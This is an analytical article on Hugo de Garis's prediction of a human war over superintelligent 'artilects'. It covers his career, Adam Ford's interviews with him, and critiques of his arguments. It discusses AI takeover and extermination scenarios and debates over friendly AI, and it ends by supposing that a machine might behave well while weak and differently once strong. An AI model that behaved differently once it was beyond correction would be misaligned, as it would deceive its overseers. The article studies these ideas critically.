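# Hugo de Garis on the "Artilect War": the Adam Ford interviews

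## The speaker, the interviewer and the recordings of 2011 to 2014

Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian AI researcher, predicts that humanity will split during this century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human. He expects the two sides to fight a war that kills billions of people, probably in the second half of the century.

De Garis has been working on the idea of an "Artilect War" since a 1989 essay, and he devoted a book to it in 2005. Adam Ford, an Australian conference organiser and interviewer, has filmed interviews with him about it since about 2011.

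De Garis has his own vocabulary, and the recordings are hard to follow without it. These definitions come from his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*. An *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence, which he puts at trillions of trillions of times the human level. *Cosmists* (from "cosmos") want to build artilects. *Terrans* (from "terra", the earth) oppose building them because the machines might destroy humanity. *Cyborgs* want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. *Species dominance* is the question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species, which divides the three groups. *Gigadeath* is a death toll in the billions.

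The *artilect war* is the war de Garis predicts between two human sides, the Cosmists and the Terrans. They would fight before or while artilects emerge, so the scenario differs from the robot uprisings in films, although de Garis thinks artilects might also wipe people out.

### A career in artificial brains

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later collaborated with de Garis, profiled him around 2001 in *Hugo de Garis*. According to the profile, de Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and started out in theoretical physics, working for a time with the physicist David Bohm. He then moved to AI, took a doctorate in Brussels, and from 1993 to 2000 worked at ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory in Japan, where he ran the CAM-Brain project.

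CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell changes state at every time step, by a fixed rule that depends on the states of its neighbours. De Garis wanted to grow small neural networks inside such a grid instead of designing them by hand. A special computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, would generate random networks on reprogrammable chips, score each on a set task, discard the bad ones, copy the good ones with slight mutations, and repeat the process.

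De Garis guessed that perhaps one mutant in a hundred would improve on its parent, Bashor (1999) reported for the Berkeley Lab in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. Hundreds of generations, run in about a second, would then produce a circuit that did its task well. Engineers would build the artificial brain by loading thousands of these circuits, or modules, into memory and connecting them according to a human-designed plan.

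One weakness, visible early on, was that somebody had to specify exactly which outputs a module should give for which inputs before it could be evolved. Goertzel pointed out that much learning doesn't come in that form. Learning to get along with other minds, for instance, doesn't have one right answer for each input.

In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis said he expected a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. By the end of 1997 he expected to have the machine, a life-sized robot kitten named Robokoneko, and a 10,000-module brain architecture to control it. He predicted that brain-like computers would be a trillion-dollar industry within 20 years.

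The numbers in that abstract are a little inconsistent. At roughly 100 neurons per module, the kitten's 10,000 modules would contain about a million neurons, a thousandth of the billion targeted. A billion neurons would require ten million modules, and de Garis tentatively planned a brain of that size for a national project he hoped for, which would employ 2,000 engineers and run until 2005.

Two years later, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project* (1999), de Garis called the billion neurons the "original aim" and planned for at most 40 million, a cut by a factor of 25, in up to 32,000 modules. The machine's date had also slipped, from the end of 1997 to the first quarter of 1999. The kitten was still meant to demonstrate the brain, and de Garis told Bashor that it would be a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour.

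The hardware did get built, though. According to a 1999 biography from the Krasnow Institute, the Virginia research centre that hosted his seminars, he had recently taken delivery of a CAM-Brain Machine. In February 2000 he moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought another for half a million dollars.

The account of what happened next comes mostly from de Garis, whose aggrieved version Broderick (2002) forwarded to a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Starlab's old building had inadequate air conditioning, and the power often went off when someone turned the machine on. The machine worked properly after a move to a bigger building. By then, de Garis writes, the chief executive had stopped reading his emails and still owed money to the machine's hardware designer, who had access to it over the internet and eventually switched it off. De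 Garis had $100,000 of his own in the company and didn't feel able to confront the chief executive. By the time Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, he had seen the machine running for about a month.

He says that in that month it did evolve circuits in a few seconds. He also says it ran 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons each, which he rounds to "nearly 100 million neurons" (the product is 64 million). But that figure is the hardware's capacity. None of these accounts describes a finished brain or a robot kitten controlled by one, and even Goertzel, who admired the work, conceded that Robokoneko might never be completed.

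De Garis taught at Utah State University from 2001 to 2006 and then moved to China, first to Wuhan and later to Xiamen. There he directed a "China-Brain Project", which had 3 million yuan (around $436,000) over four years from early 2008 to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules, less than half the number he had planned for the kitten in 1999. He left the project before the four years were up. In September 2010, Nguyen (2010), in *2010 Australian Singularity Summit Talk*, described it as one that de Garis had "formerly led", and de Garis retired late that year. A biography from after his retirement describes him as "building China's first artificial brain" at Xiamen but doesn't mention a completed one.

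This perhaps counts somewhat against the dates in his prediction, since he was repeatedly too optimistic about a project that he ran himself. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would fight over artilects, which is a political question and doesn't depend on whether the robot kitten worked. He was also cautious in one respect, telling Goertzel around 2001 that "real AI" was still many decades away because nobody had a clue how the brain works.

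De Garis used his free time in retirement to take up graduate-level pure mathematics and mathematical physics, and he put home videos of his own lectures on YouTube (Danaylov, 2012, *Hugo de Garis on AI*). He was no longer building the machines he warned about when Ford began filming him.

### Adam Ford

Ford came to de Garis through conferences. In September 2010 he organised a Singularity Summit in Australia, which drew a little over a hundred people. According to Nguyen, who spoke at it, this was the first such summit outside America, where the Singularity Institute organised them. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes too fast to foresee. Ford coordinated a second summit, in Melbourne, in August 2011 and was promoting a third a year later, in Ford (2012), *Singularity Summit*.

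By September 2013 Ford sat on the board of Humanity+, an international organisation for transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings. He was also president of its Australian branch, which he had founded. 33rd Square's *Adam Ford on The Technological Singularity* (2013) lists these posts and mentions his next conference, "Science, Technology & the Future", a name he now also uses for his interviews. He worked as a data architect and analyst, according to a speaker's biography for the Australian convention Skepticon, which also describes him as a "grass roots journalist" with a documentary about AI in progress.

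In *Adam Ford Interview* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson counted 506 videos on Ford's YouTube channel, almost all conversations with futurists. Ford interviewed Hanson outdoors in Oxford on a freezing December afternoon, about topics from utopia to whole brain emulation, and cut the recording to 31 minutes.

Ford seems to have usually worked this way. When the AI researcher Steve Omohundro came to Melbourne for the 2011 summit, Ford filmed him over two days beside a lake in the botanical gardens, at the observatory there, and inside a Faraday cage at the university (Omohundro, 2011, *Adam Ford Interviews*). Ford recorded even more with Goertzel. Goertzel's online list of talks and interviews includes a seven-part interview with Ford from May 2011, four more videos from a single day in Hong Kong that December, and another from April 2013.

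Ford was also, in a sense, de Garis's promoter. He signed a notice for the 2011 summit as coordinator, and Josling (2011) passed it on to a local computing group in *Last day for early bird tickets for SIngularity Summit Australia*. To help sell tickets, the notice quotes de Garis's claim, from the History Channel documentary *Prophets of Doom*, that species dominance will "eclipse any other human issue this century".

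### The recordings

The first recording with a known setting is a panel at the Nova Cinema in Melbourne, held after the Australian premiere of *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The organisers had scheduled the premiere for 19 August 2011 as a lead-in to the summit. De Garis and Goertzel, who both appear in the film, had agreed to take questions afterwards, and Omohundro joined them. Ford filmed and edited the discussion, and Omohundro (2012) put it online the following April in *Melbourne Panel after Transcendent Man Premiere*. The post has no transcript, and its one-sentence description establishes only that the three men discussed the film and answered questions from the audience.

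It is less clear whether de Garis also spoke at the summit itself, on 20 and 21 August at RMIT University. The organisers' announcement, *The Future of Technology* (2011), has both him and Goertzel "presenting at the summit", and ISPR's *Call* (2011), a copy dated 25 July, has the same wording. But the announcement's list of speakers and subjects omits him, although it had been updated since Ford sent round a version in June, with Omohundro and the roboticist Ray Jarvis added. The list ends with "and many more", so de Garis may well have given a talk, but an announcement alone doesn't confirm it.

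The second recording bears most directly on his prediction. On 19 July 2014 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank where Ford was an affiliate scholar, posted an interview in which Ford asks de Garis about "the future of the intelligence explosion". IEET's *Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists three questions: what the stakes are in building strong AI, meaning AI with general intelligence like a person's, what we stand to lose if the gamble fails, and what we stand to gain if it succeeds. The answers are only in the video. The accompanying text is a short biography of de Garis, with no transcript and no place or date of filming.

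The biography gives de Garis's age as 64. He was born in 1947, which suggests it was written in 2011 or 2012. He was 66 or 67 by July 2014, so IEET had attached an older biography to its post.

The clue is weaker than it looks, because Danaylov, a podcaster who interviewed de Garis separately, published nearly the same biography in June 2012, with the same age and the same list of seven countries he had lived in. It looks like a stock text used to introduce him. 2011 or 2012 is still a good guess for Ford's interview, but someone could have attached the text to a slightly later recording without updating it. The interview could date from August 2011 in particular, since Ford was filming his summit guests around Melbourne that week, but nothing in the post connects it to that week.

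The third item, IEET's *The Singularity* (2013), presents an "experimental video mashup" that features Goertzel and de Garis over a track by the electronic musician Tycho. It went online on 21 November 2013, and IEET reposted it two weeks later. The description credits the music but doesn't name an editor, so Ford's authorship is an inference. The best hint is that the 2014 post of his interview also carries the title of a second item, about de Garis and Goertzel on the singularity, which could be this mashup. The mashup is also poor evidence of the speakers' views, because an editor picked the sentences.

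These recordings are most easily confused with *Singularity or Bust*, a 48-minute documentary that Raj Dye released in 2012. According to Goertzel, it deals mainly with his own thinking and with the robotics and AI work that he and de Garis did together in Xiamen in 2009. An extract appeared online on 1 November 2013, less than three weeks before the mashup, and IEET reposted it too, as *The Artilect War* (2014). IEET thus carried three short items with de Garis within eight months, but only Dye's is described as showing him talking about the war.

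Danaylov's interview is a separate 90-minute recording, made over Skype, and it ranges from Moore's law to the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens). De Garis had already appeared on television in *Prophets of Doom* and in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, which presented him as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist. He expected cinema to have a greater effect. According to Danaylov, he was advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance and thought the subject would be mainstream by 2014.

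A Ford interview gave de Garis more room than a clip in somebody else's documentary. The three questions in IEET's post let him begin from the artilect and describe the good and bad futures in his own terms. They also take a good deal for granted. Calling strong AI a "gamble" assumes that someone will be able to choose whether to take it, and none of the questions addresses why a disagreement about machines should lead people to kill each other by the billion. The questions also leave out the billion neurons that were due in 2001. Ford may have followed up on camera.

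Goertzel, who knew de Garis and his work, was the person best placed to press him on the war. He had written in his profile that he doubted there would be another world war. If one did come, he expected it to be about religion, money and national pride. At the Nova Cinema the two shared a panel with Omohundro and had a film to discuss and audience questions to answer, which can't have left much time for that argument. Their debates on Ford's channel came more than a decade later.

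## The argument that humans will go to war over artilects

De Garis wrote the first version of the argument in May 1989, more than twenty years before Ford filmed him. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom might lead. He expected the question of whether to build artilects to come up within 20 to 50 years. He worried about a machine that makes random changes to itself and keeps whatever works, because nobody could predict how it would come to regard people.

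He already expected a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale", but he looked for ways to avoid it. One was a ban, or at least a moratorium, on artilects beyond an agreed level. He doubted that a world state strong enough to enforce a ban would exist in time, and thought this alone was a good reason to set up a skeleton world government within a generation. Another option was to move the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and take the consequences. He conceded that some Terran politicians would find even this too risky, since the artilects might come back. In a companion article, *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis called for a world conference on the subject.

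By 2001 de Garis had given up on these solutions. "I see no way out of a gigadeath artilect war," he wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). In a book draft from the same year, he called a major war "almost certain". Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the finished book, published in 2005, to the premise of a summer blockbuster, but accepted that de Garis meant it. In March 2008 he presented a short version of his argument at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis.

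The old solutions remain in the later texts, but there they help cause the war. In the 2001 draft, the Cosmists leave for space in secret, and war breaks out after the Terrans discover their colony. (De Garis had been talking about an escape from a Terran Earth since at least 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised his interview with Wired.) In the 2008 paper, a world government exists by mid-century, and the Terrans seize it in a coup to exterminate the Cosmists.

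De Garis wrote in the draft that the details of how the war starts "don't matter too much", because most routes end in gigadeath. He tells two quite different stories with the same ending, which could mean that the conclusion is robust or that he settled on it first. His confidence also varies, even within the 2008 paper. He writes in its abstract that the war "will" kill billions, and a few pages later that it "may" happen.

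### The computing estimate

The argument begins with the claim that artilects are physically possible, and by an enormous margin. In the 2008 paper de Garis starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extends the trend until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object's total speed is

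10²⁴ bits × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ switches per second.

He rounds this up to 10⁴⁰ in the paper, although he did the same multiplication in the 2001 draft and left it at 10³⁹. For the brain he multiplies the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signals per connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections × 10 signals per second = 10¹⁶ signals per second.

Dividing 10⁴⁰ by 10¹⁶ gives 10²⁴, hence the phrase "trillions of trillions of times the human level". For an asteroid-sized machine, de Garis puts the speed at 10⁵² and the ratio at 10³⁶.

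Heat is the obvious obstacle. Ordinary computers erase information as they run, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that every erased bit must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a hand-held machine that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis himself wrote that such circuits would explode. His answer is reversible computing, in which a circuit never destroys information and so need not release this heat. The principle is sound, but nobody has built anything close to the machine he needs.

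The 2020 date was wrong as well. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and a very cold vacuum. Hard drives at the time used about 100,000 atoms per bit.

This matters less than it might seem, because his margin is so large. With 100,000 atoms per bit and each bit switching a modest billion times per second, a solid hand-held block would still reach 10²⁸ switches per second, a trillion times his figure for the brain, if someone could manufacture it and keep it cool. His estimate could be a trillion times too high and the machine would still far exceed a brain in raw speed.

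The bigger problem is that raw speed isn't intelligence. De Garis acknowledged this in 2008, when he noted that the top supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ operations a second but nowhere near intelligent by human standards.

De Garis replies most fully in the first chapter of the 2001 draft, where he mentions that colleagues had accused him of confusing the two. He was open to the idea, which he attributes to the physicist Roger Penrose, that a conscious machine needs something besides computation. But he argued that nature builds intelligent, conscious creatures out of molecules every time a baby grows, so science can sooner or later copy the process. Molecule-sized robots would let neuroscientists see how brain circuits work. Engineers would use each discovery in the next artificial brain, until they had an "intelligence theory" that explained why Einstein's brain outperformed most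 others and could build better ones.

This is a good argument that human-level machines are possible. It is a much weaker argument for machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent, since babies don't show that such machines are possible, and nobody knows how intelligence grows with computing capacity at such scales. Elsewhere in the draft, he allows a trillion bits to simulate each neuron and calculates that an asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ simulated human brains. That figure counts storage and the 10³⁶ figure compares speeds, so they don't contradict each other, but neither measures intelligence.

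People could go to war over machines that were merely a good deal smarter than they are, so the argument doesn't depend on the big number. The number mostly helps explain the Cosmists, the most fanatical of whom reason that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings.

### The steps to war

The political part of the argument starts with household robots. De Garis imagined people buying machines to clean, keep them company and teach their children, and replacing the machines every few years with cleverer models, as they did with personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s. In his scenario, the industry would become the largest in the world, millions of people would depend on it for a living, and its bosses would mostly be Cosmists out of self-interest.

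Governments would be even less willing to stop. De Garis expected a long rivalry between the United States and China, in which neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. He also thought that as public fear grew, alarmed weapons researchers would resign and leave the most dangerous work increasingly to Cosmists, who worry about it least. The labs might start screening recruits for Cosmist opinions.

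The fear grows as the machines approach human intelligence. In the draft, some accident then turns the public against them. De Garis didn't claim to know what it would be, but his examples include a household robot that poisons its owners and machines that disrupt the stock market and put millions out of work. The United Nations tries to impose a ban. Some countries hold out because they would lose too much money, but nearly all eventually give in, and the Cosmists go underground.

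In the 2008 version, de Garis leaves out the accident and the ban. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. The debate gets nastier, and people start assassinating the heads of brain-building companies and burning down robot factories. The Terrans then strike first, planning to kill some millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have been expecting the attack and strike back.

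In both versions, the Cyborgs would avert the conflict only if everybody upgraded at the same rate, an idea de Garis calls naive. A few cubic millimetres of artilect material could turn someone into an "artilect in human disguise", and Terrans would become more frightened because they couldn't tell Cyborgs from ordinary humans.

So humans do the killing on both sides. De Garis told Bayley, who interviewed him for Vice, "I reject the Terminator scenario," because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. The draft's glossary uses a separate term, "species dominance war", for a war between humans and artilects. De Garis gives humans no chance of winning such a war, and the Terrans fight the artilect war to avoid it.

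### Why the Terrans would strike first

The Terrans have a reason to strike first, before artilects exist. Until then they face only other humans, and de Garis gives them at least an even chance of winning, but afterwards they have no chance. If they believe that artilects might exterminate humanity and that only force will stop the Cosmists, every year they wait makes their position worse. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to strike soon.

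Political scientists would call this preventive war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that negotiation can fail in such cases because the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. The Cosmists would find it even harder to make a credible promise, because they would be making it on behalf of machines they don't understand.

But the Terrans' calculation favors a strike only if it kills relatively few people. Suppose that there are eight billion people, that a strike has an even chance of preventing artilects for good, and that it kills ten million. If the Terrans count only people now alive, they should expect the strike to save more lives than it takes as long as they put the risk of extermination above 0.25%. If extermination were otherwise certain, the strike would save four billion lives on average, and ten million is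 0.25% of that. If the strike sets off a war that kills four billion, the threshold rises to 100%, so even Terrans who were certain of extermination could expect the strike to save only as many lives as it took.

De Garis's argument therefore works only if the Terrans either misjudge how well the Cosmists have prepared or care more about the species surviving than about how many people die. He thinks humanity would be more likely to survive a human war than an extermination by artilects. That is a coherent reason to fight, and leaders have misjudged wars before. Still, the war is much less inevitable than he suggests, because the prospect of gigadeath is itself a strong reason not to start it.

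Timing is another weak point. One reader wrote to de Garis that if machine intelligence grew exponentially, events would settle the matter before the two camps had finished arguing. De Garis replied that this criticism had made him think the most. In the draft, he calls the years between the first signs of intelligence in the machines and its explosive growth the "climbing time", and he concedes that there will be no artilect war if it lasts less than about five years. He expected it to last at least ten years and probably decades, starting no earlier than 2030, because engineers would have to work out the brain piece by piece. That reason is less convincing now, because the language models of the 2020s came from training large networks on text, without working out the brain in this way.

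The argument also requires that nobody can show an artilect is safe. De Garis believes this because he expects engineers to evolve artilects rather than design them. The argument further requires that a ban on artilects would fail. He feared that nanotechnology would let people build them in basements, so that democracies would have to become police states to stop them. But the largest AI models of the 2020s have needed huge data centres, which are much easier for inspectors to find than basements.

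Finally, a war on that scale requires the two sides to be evenly matched. The draft is least convincing on this point. In chapter 6, nearly every country has sided with the Terrans, and the Cosmists are a colony of perhaps a few hundred people on an asteroid, disguised as miners or a religious order. Yet they invent a weapon better than anything on Earth, such as a "nano-plague" that destroys human brains. In chapter 8, de Garis considers whether the Cosmists might simply escape, build their artilects and leave the solar system without anyone being harmed. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because billions of Terrans would out-invent a small colony and hunt it down. This conflicts with chapter 6, where the small colony out-invents Earth.

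That escape is one of eight peaceful or nearly peaceful outcomes he considers in the chapter. In others, the Terrans win quickly with few losses, Cosmism dies out, everyone becomes a Cyborg, or alien super-artilects step in to save humanity. He finds none of them likely enough, usually because the Terrans wouldn't tolerate the risk or a few fanatical Cosmists would carry on. The list doesn't include a moratorium that holds, which was his own idea from 1989.

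### The death toll

De Garis bases his estimate of billions of deaths on a graph of past wars' death tolls. In the 2008 version, he plots the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, then extends the line to the late 21st century. In the 2001 essay, he extrapolated from the 200 million people who died "for political reasons" in the 20th century, a total that includes purges and genocides as well as wars. By 2008 he had raised that total to about 300 million.

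If war deaths grow at a constant rate from 1 million in 1815 to between 50 and 100 million in 1945, the arithmetic does produce billions by 2090. The range is about 4 to 17 billion, and the upper figure is more people than are likely to be alive. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. Historians usually put the Napoleonic Wars at several million dead, and starting from 5 million gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.8 billion. The choice of wars matters too. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people in China in the middle of the 19th century, which doesn't fit a steady rise, and neither do the eight decades since 1945 without a war on the scale of either world war.

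Researchers who study all recorded wars, not just three big ones, find that war sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that most wars are fairly small and a few are so large that they account for much of the killing. A run of growing wars can appear in such data by chance. *Only the Dead* (Braumoeller, 2019) found no significant change over the past two centuries in how deadly wars tend to become once they have begun. This is evidence against both the optimistic view that war is fading away and the view that wars are growing deadlier.

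Cirillo and Taleb (2016) studied two thousand years of conflict in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* and found no trend in the time between very large conflicts. They also concluded that the average of past death tolls seriously understates the danger, because the worst possible war probably hasn't happened yet.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, comes closest to testing the gigadeath prediction directly. He fitted a model to 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and used it to estimate the time until a war with a billion battle deaths. The median estimate was 1,339 years, with a range from a few hundred years to more than ten thousand. This implies roughly a 5% chance per century. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to a war about sixty times larger than any in the data and assumes that the underlying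 pattern stays the same. Including civilian deaths would raise the chance.

De Garis is right that a war could kill billions, and a 5% chance of that is frightening enough. Large nuclear arsenals already make it possible, so he doesn't need the graph to show it. But the statistics don't support his claim that gigadeath is the "characteristic" toll of a major war in this century. They also can't show whether people would fight over artilects at all.

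### The audience votes

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% Cosmists and 90% Terrans. In the 2001 draft he reports that the votes split between 60/40 and 40/60, and he gives the same figures in 2008. He worried that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

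De Garis's audience votes are weak evidence about humanity. He doesn't give the number of votes or the size of the audiences. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just listened to a man who finds them magnificent. He also admits in the draft that he chose the names "Cosmist" and "Terran" to favour the Cosmists.

Polls with representative samples give quite different results. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors campaign against building such systems, and neither question matches de Garis's. Many of the Americans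 would presumably accept superhuman AI if it were proved safe, an option de Garis didn't offer his audiences. Even so, the results are much closer to his original guess than to an even split.

His scenario doesn't really depend on the votes. In chapter 6 of the draft he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans in the end, because fear is stronger than awe. But in chapter 8 he dismisses a quick Terran victory, partly because he expects the two camps to become aware of the problem in roughly equal numbers. A large Terran majority would make a ban easier to pass and leave fewer people to fight it. The death toll would then depend on the asteroid colony and its secret weapon.

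De Garis thinks that most people are torn, as he is. For about ten years he presented both sides without choosing one, until friends called him a hypocrite and he chose to be a Cosmist. He describes himself as publicly Terran, because he is raising the alarm, and privately Cosmist. In the 2001 essay he writes that losing the human species would be a smaller tragedy than never creating artilects, and admits that this sounds monstrous.

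He isn't always so cold about it. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he writes in the draft that the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. He asks himself whether he would continue his work if he were certain it would lead to billions of deaths, and writes that the Cosmist in him would go on but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive.

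## How critics and AI safety researchers received the idea

Many early critics objected to the idea of godlike machines and paid little attention to the war. Chris Malcolm, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called de Garis's ideas "entertaining science fiction horror stories". In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) wrote that he was surprised so many well-educated people took machine takeover seriously, and set out to explain why it was "silly". But even if artilects were impossible, people could still fight over them if many believed in the danger, as Malcolm complained many did.

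In a line on the back cover of de Garis's 2005 book, Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist at the University of Reading, compared the prospect it describes to a nightmare from the *Terminator* films. He probably didn't mean this as a dismissal, though it sounds like one. According to his former colleague Mark Bishop, Warwick had himself predicted in 1997 that machines would overtake people. He thought robots already had the brain power of an insect and would soon have that of a cat. The comparison doesn't fit de Garis's view very well, since he rejects the *Terminator* scenario.

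In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, criticizes popular books about AI by comparing them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the AI version, evolution takes God's place, and people copy their minds into machines and live forever as software. Geraci's main examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He lists de Garis as a supporting author and cites his suggestion that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable.

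De Garis would probably accept the religious part. In his 2008 paper he calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" for people who have given up traditional religions but still feel the religious impulse. In his 2001 draft he writes that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with "religious awe". He fits the rest of Geraci's pattern less well, because his apocalypse has a great battle and new gods but doesn't promise that any human will be saved.

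Geraci doesn't treat the religious pattern as proof that the predictions are false. If anything, the pattern makes the war slightly more plausible, since people have often fought over religion. Goertzel expected another world war to be caused by religion, money and national pride, and the Cosmists would supply all three.

### Kurzweil and the BBC

Kurzweil accepted that superhuman machines were coming but expected things to go well. The BBC programme *Human V2.0*, which set him against de Garis, aired on 24 October 2006. The synopsis in TheTVDB's *Human v2.0* (2009) describes two possible futures: people download themselves into computers and live forever, or a race of destructive superintelligent machines rises.

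Kurzweil is optimistic largely because he expects people to merge with their technology and share its powers. In de Garis's terms, this makes him a Cyborg. De Garis thinks it naive to expect everyone to merge, though if they did, there would be no separate human species for artilects to exterminate and no Terrans to object.

Three days after the broadcast, The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006) described the programme's futurists as "four cranks" and complained that Kurzweil's claims "went unchallenged". De Garis was there to disagree with Kurzweil, but only about the consequences of the technology Kurzweil predicted. The reviewer wanted someone who doubted the predictions themselves.

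Two objections in The Register's review of the programme also apply to de Garis. The review accused the programme of equating the mind with the brain, and of treating the brain as a deterministic computer. It also pointed out that Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not the power of a computer. Its further claim, that software was getting worse so fast that the singularity was receding, has not held up.

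### The break with the transhumanists

De Garis had lost patience with the optimists by August 2012, when he published an essay on the website of *H+ Magazine*. The magazine belonged to Humanity+, and Ford was on that organisation's board by 2013. The essay attacked transhumanists in general and the Singularity Institute in particular, because the Institute's researchers hoped to build "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked there, had introduced the term for advanced AI designed to benefit humans and to keep doing so as it changes itself.

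De Garis (2012) calls the transhumanists "childishly optimistic" in *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, a passage of the essay that circulated separately. He writes that they look forward to longer lives and better memories and ignore the machines that will make such improvements trivial. Using his usual assumptions about atomic computing, he calculates that a cubic millimetre of sand could out-compute a human brain by a factor of a quintillion (10¹⁸). The arithmetic is about right, since a grain that size contains roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, which gives a ratio of about 8 × 10¹⁸. The figure measures only raw speed, but it explains why he didn't find merging reassuring, because someone who added such a grain to their brain would be almost entirely machine.

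Steve Richfield, a hostile reader, agreed with de Garis that friendly AI was foolish, but concluded that its believers were harmless because they must be too stupid to build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do the full range of human intellectual work). He worried more about wasted money and government regulation. He also thought that several companies had working prototypes of cold fusion reactors, so his technical judgement may be unreliable.

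### Five arguments against friendly AI

The essay has five arguments against the institute's project. Within days, 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarised and answered them.

De Garis called the first one "the tail wagging the dog". He thought it ridiculous to suppose that humans could anticipate the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times above their own, let alone guarantee that it would stay friendly however it changed itself.

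Yudkowsky had given the best reply eleven years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He argued that designers have to get a machine's goals right while it is still simple enough to work on, but don't have to foresee everything it will think. He reasoned that a machine whose goal is to help people will judge any change to itself by whether the change helps people, so it will avoid changes that would remove that goal. Omohundro, who shared the Melbourne panel with de Garis in 2011, had similarly expected advanced AI systems in general to protect their own goals, as Goertzel and Pitt report in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012).

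But a machine would protect a badly chosen goal as firmly as a well-chosen one. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) repeats Yudkowsky's example of a machine that has most human values but does not value novelty. It might fill the solar system with minds that have the same very satisfying experience over and over.

The first argument also counts against de Garis. Goertzel and Pitt cite his 2005 book for the view that friendly AI is "essentially an impossibility", because a vastly superior mind would almost certainly care as little about people as people care about lesser creatures. In the 2001 draft, he compares humans to mosquitoes that an artilect might swat. But if nobody can foresee an artilect's motives, how humans treat mosquitoes is no guide to them. De Garis is more careful in the draft than in the view Goertzel and Pitt attribute to him. He accepts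 that artilects might respect their makers and says only that we couldn't be certain of it.

His second argument is that artilects would be too complex to predict. He expected them to be huge neural networks modelled on the brain, and thought the only way to learn how one behaved would be to run it, by which time it might be too late. In his fifth argument, he adds that engineers will build them with genetic algorithms, the method of mutation and selection he had used in the CAM-Brain project. An evolved circuit survives because it scores well on a test, but the score doesn't show how the circuit works or what it would do in situations the test didn't cover.

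This is the best part of the essay, even though de Garis got the details wrong. The large AI models of the 2020s run on ordinary digital hardware, and developers train them through many small corrections, mostly without genetic algorithms. But these models are huge neural networks shaped in training by their results, and their developers can only partly explain them. Yudkowsky's 2001 design assumed a goal system that programmers could inspect, whereas today's models don't contain a list of goals that anyone can simply read.

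Goertzel and Pitt concede that they doubt anyone can prove an AGI friendly, because a proof would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and perhaps a formal model of the physical world. They try instead to improve the odds that an AGI will be friendly. Their nine suggestions include giving the system a stable hierarchy of goals, teaching it ethics in stages, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. Running the machine is part of the safety work in this approach, because engineers can watch and correct it while it is still weak.

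Whether they would have time depends on the "climbing time", which must be long for de Garis's war to happen. But if both camps had decades to arm themselves, engineers would also have decades to study how the machines behave, so it is hard to see why everyone else would find out too late what the machines are like. De Garis could reply that a machine might behave well while weak and differently once strong, and that early tests wouldn't rule this out.

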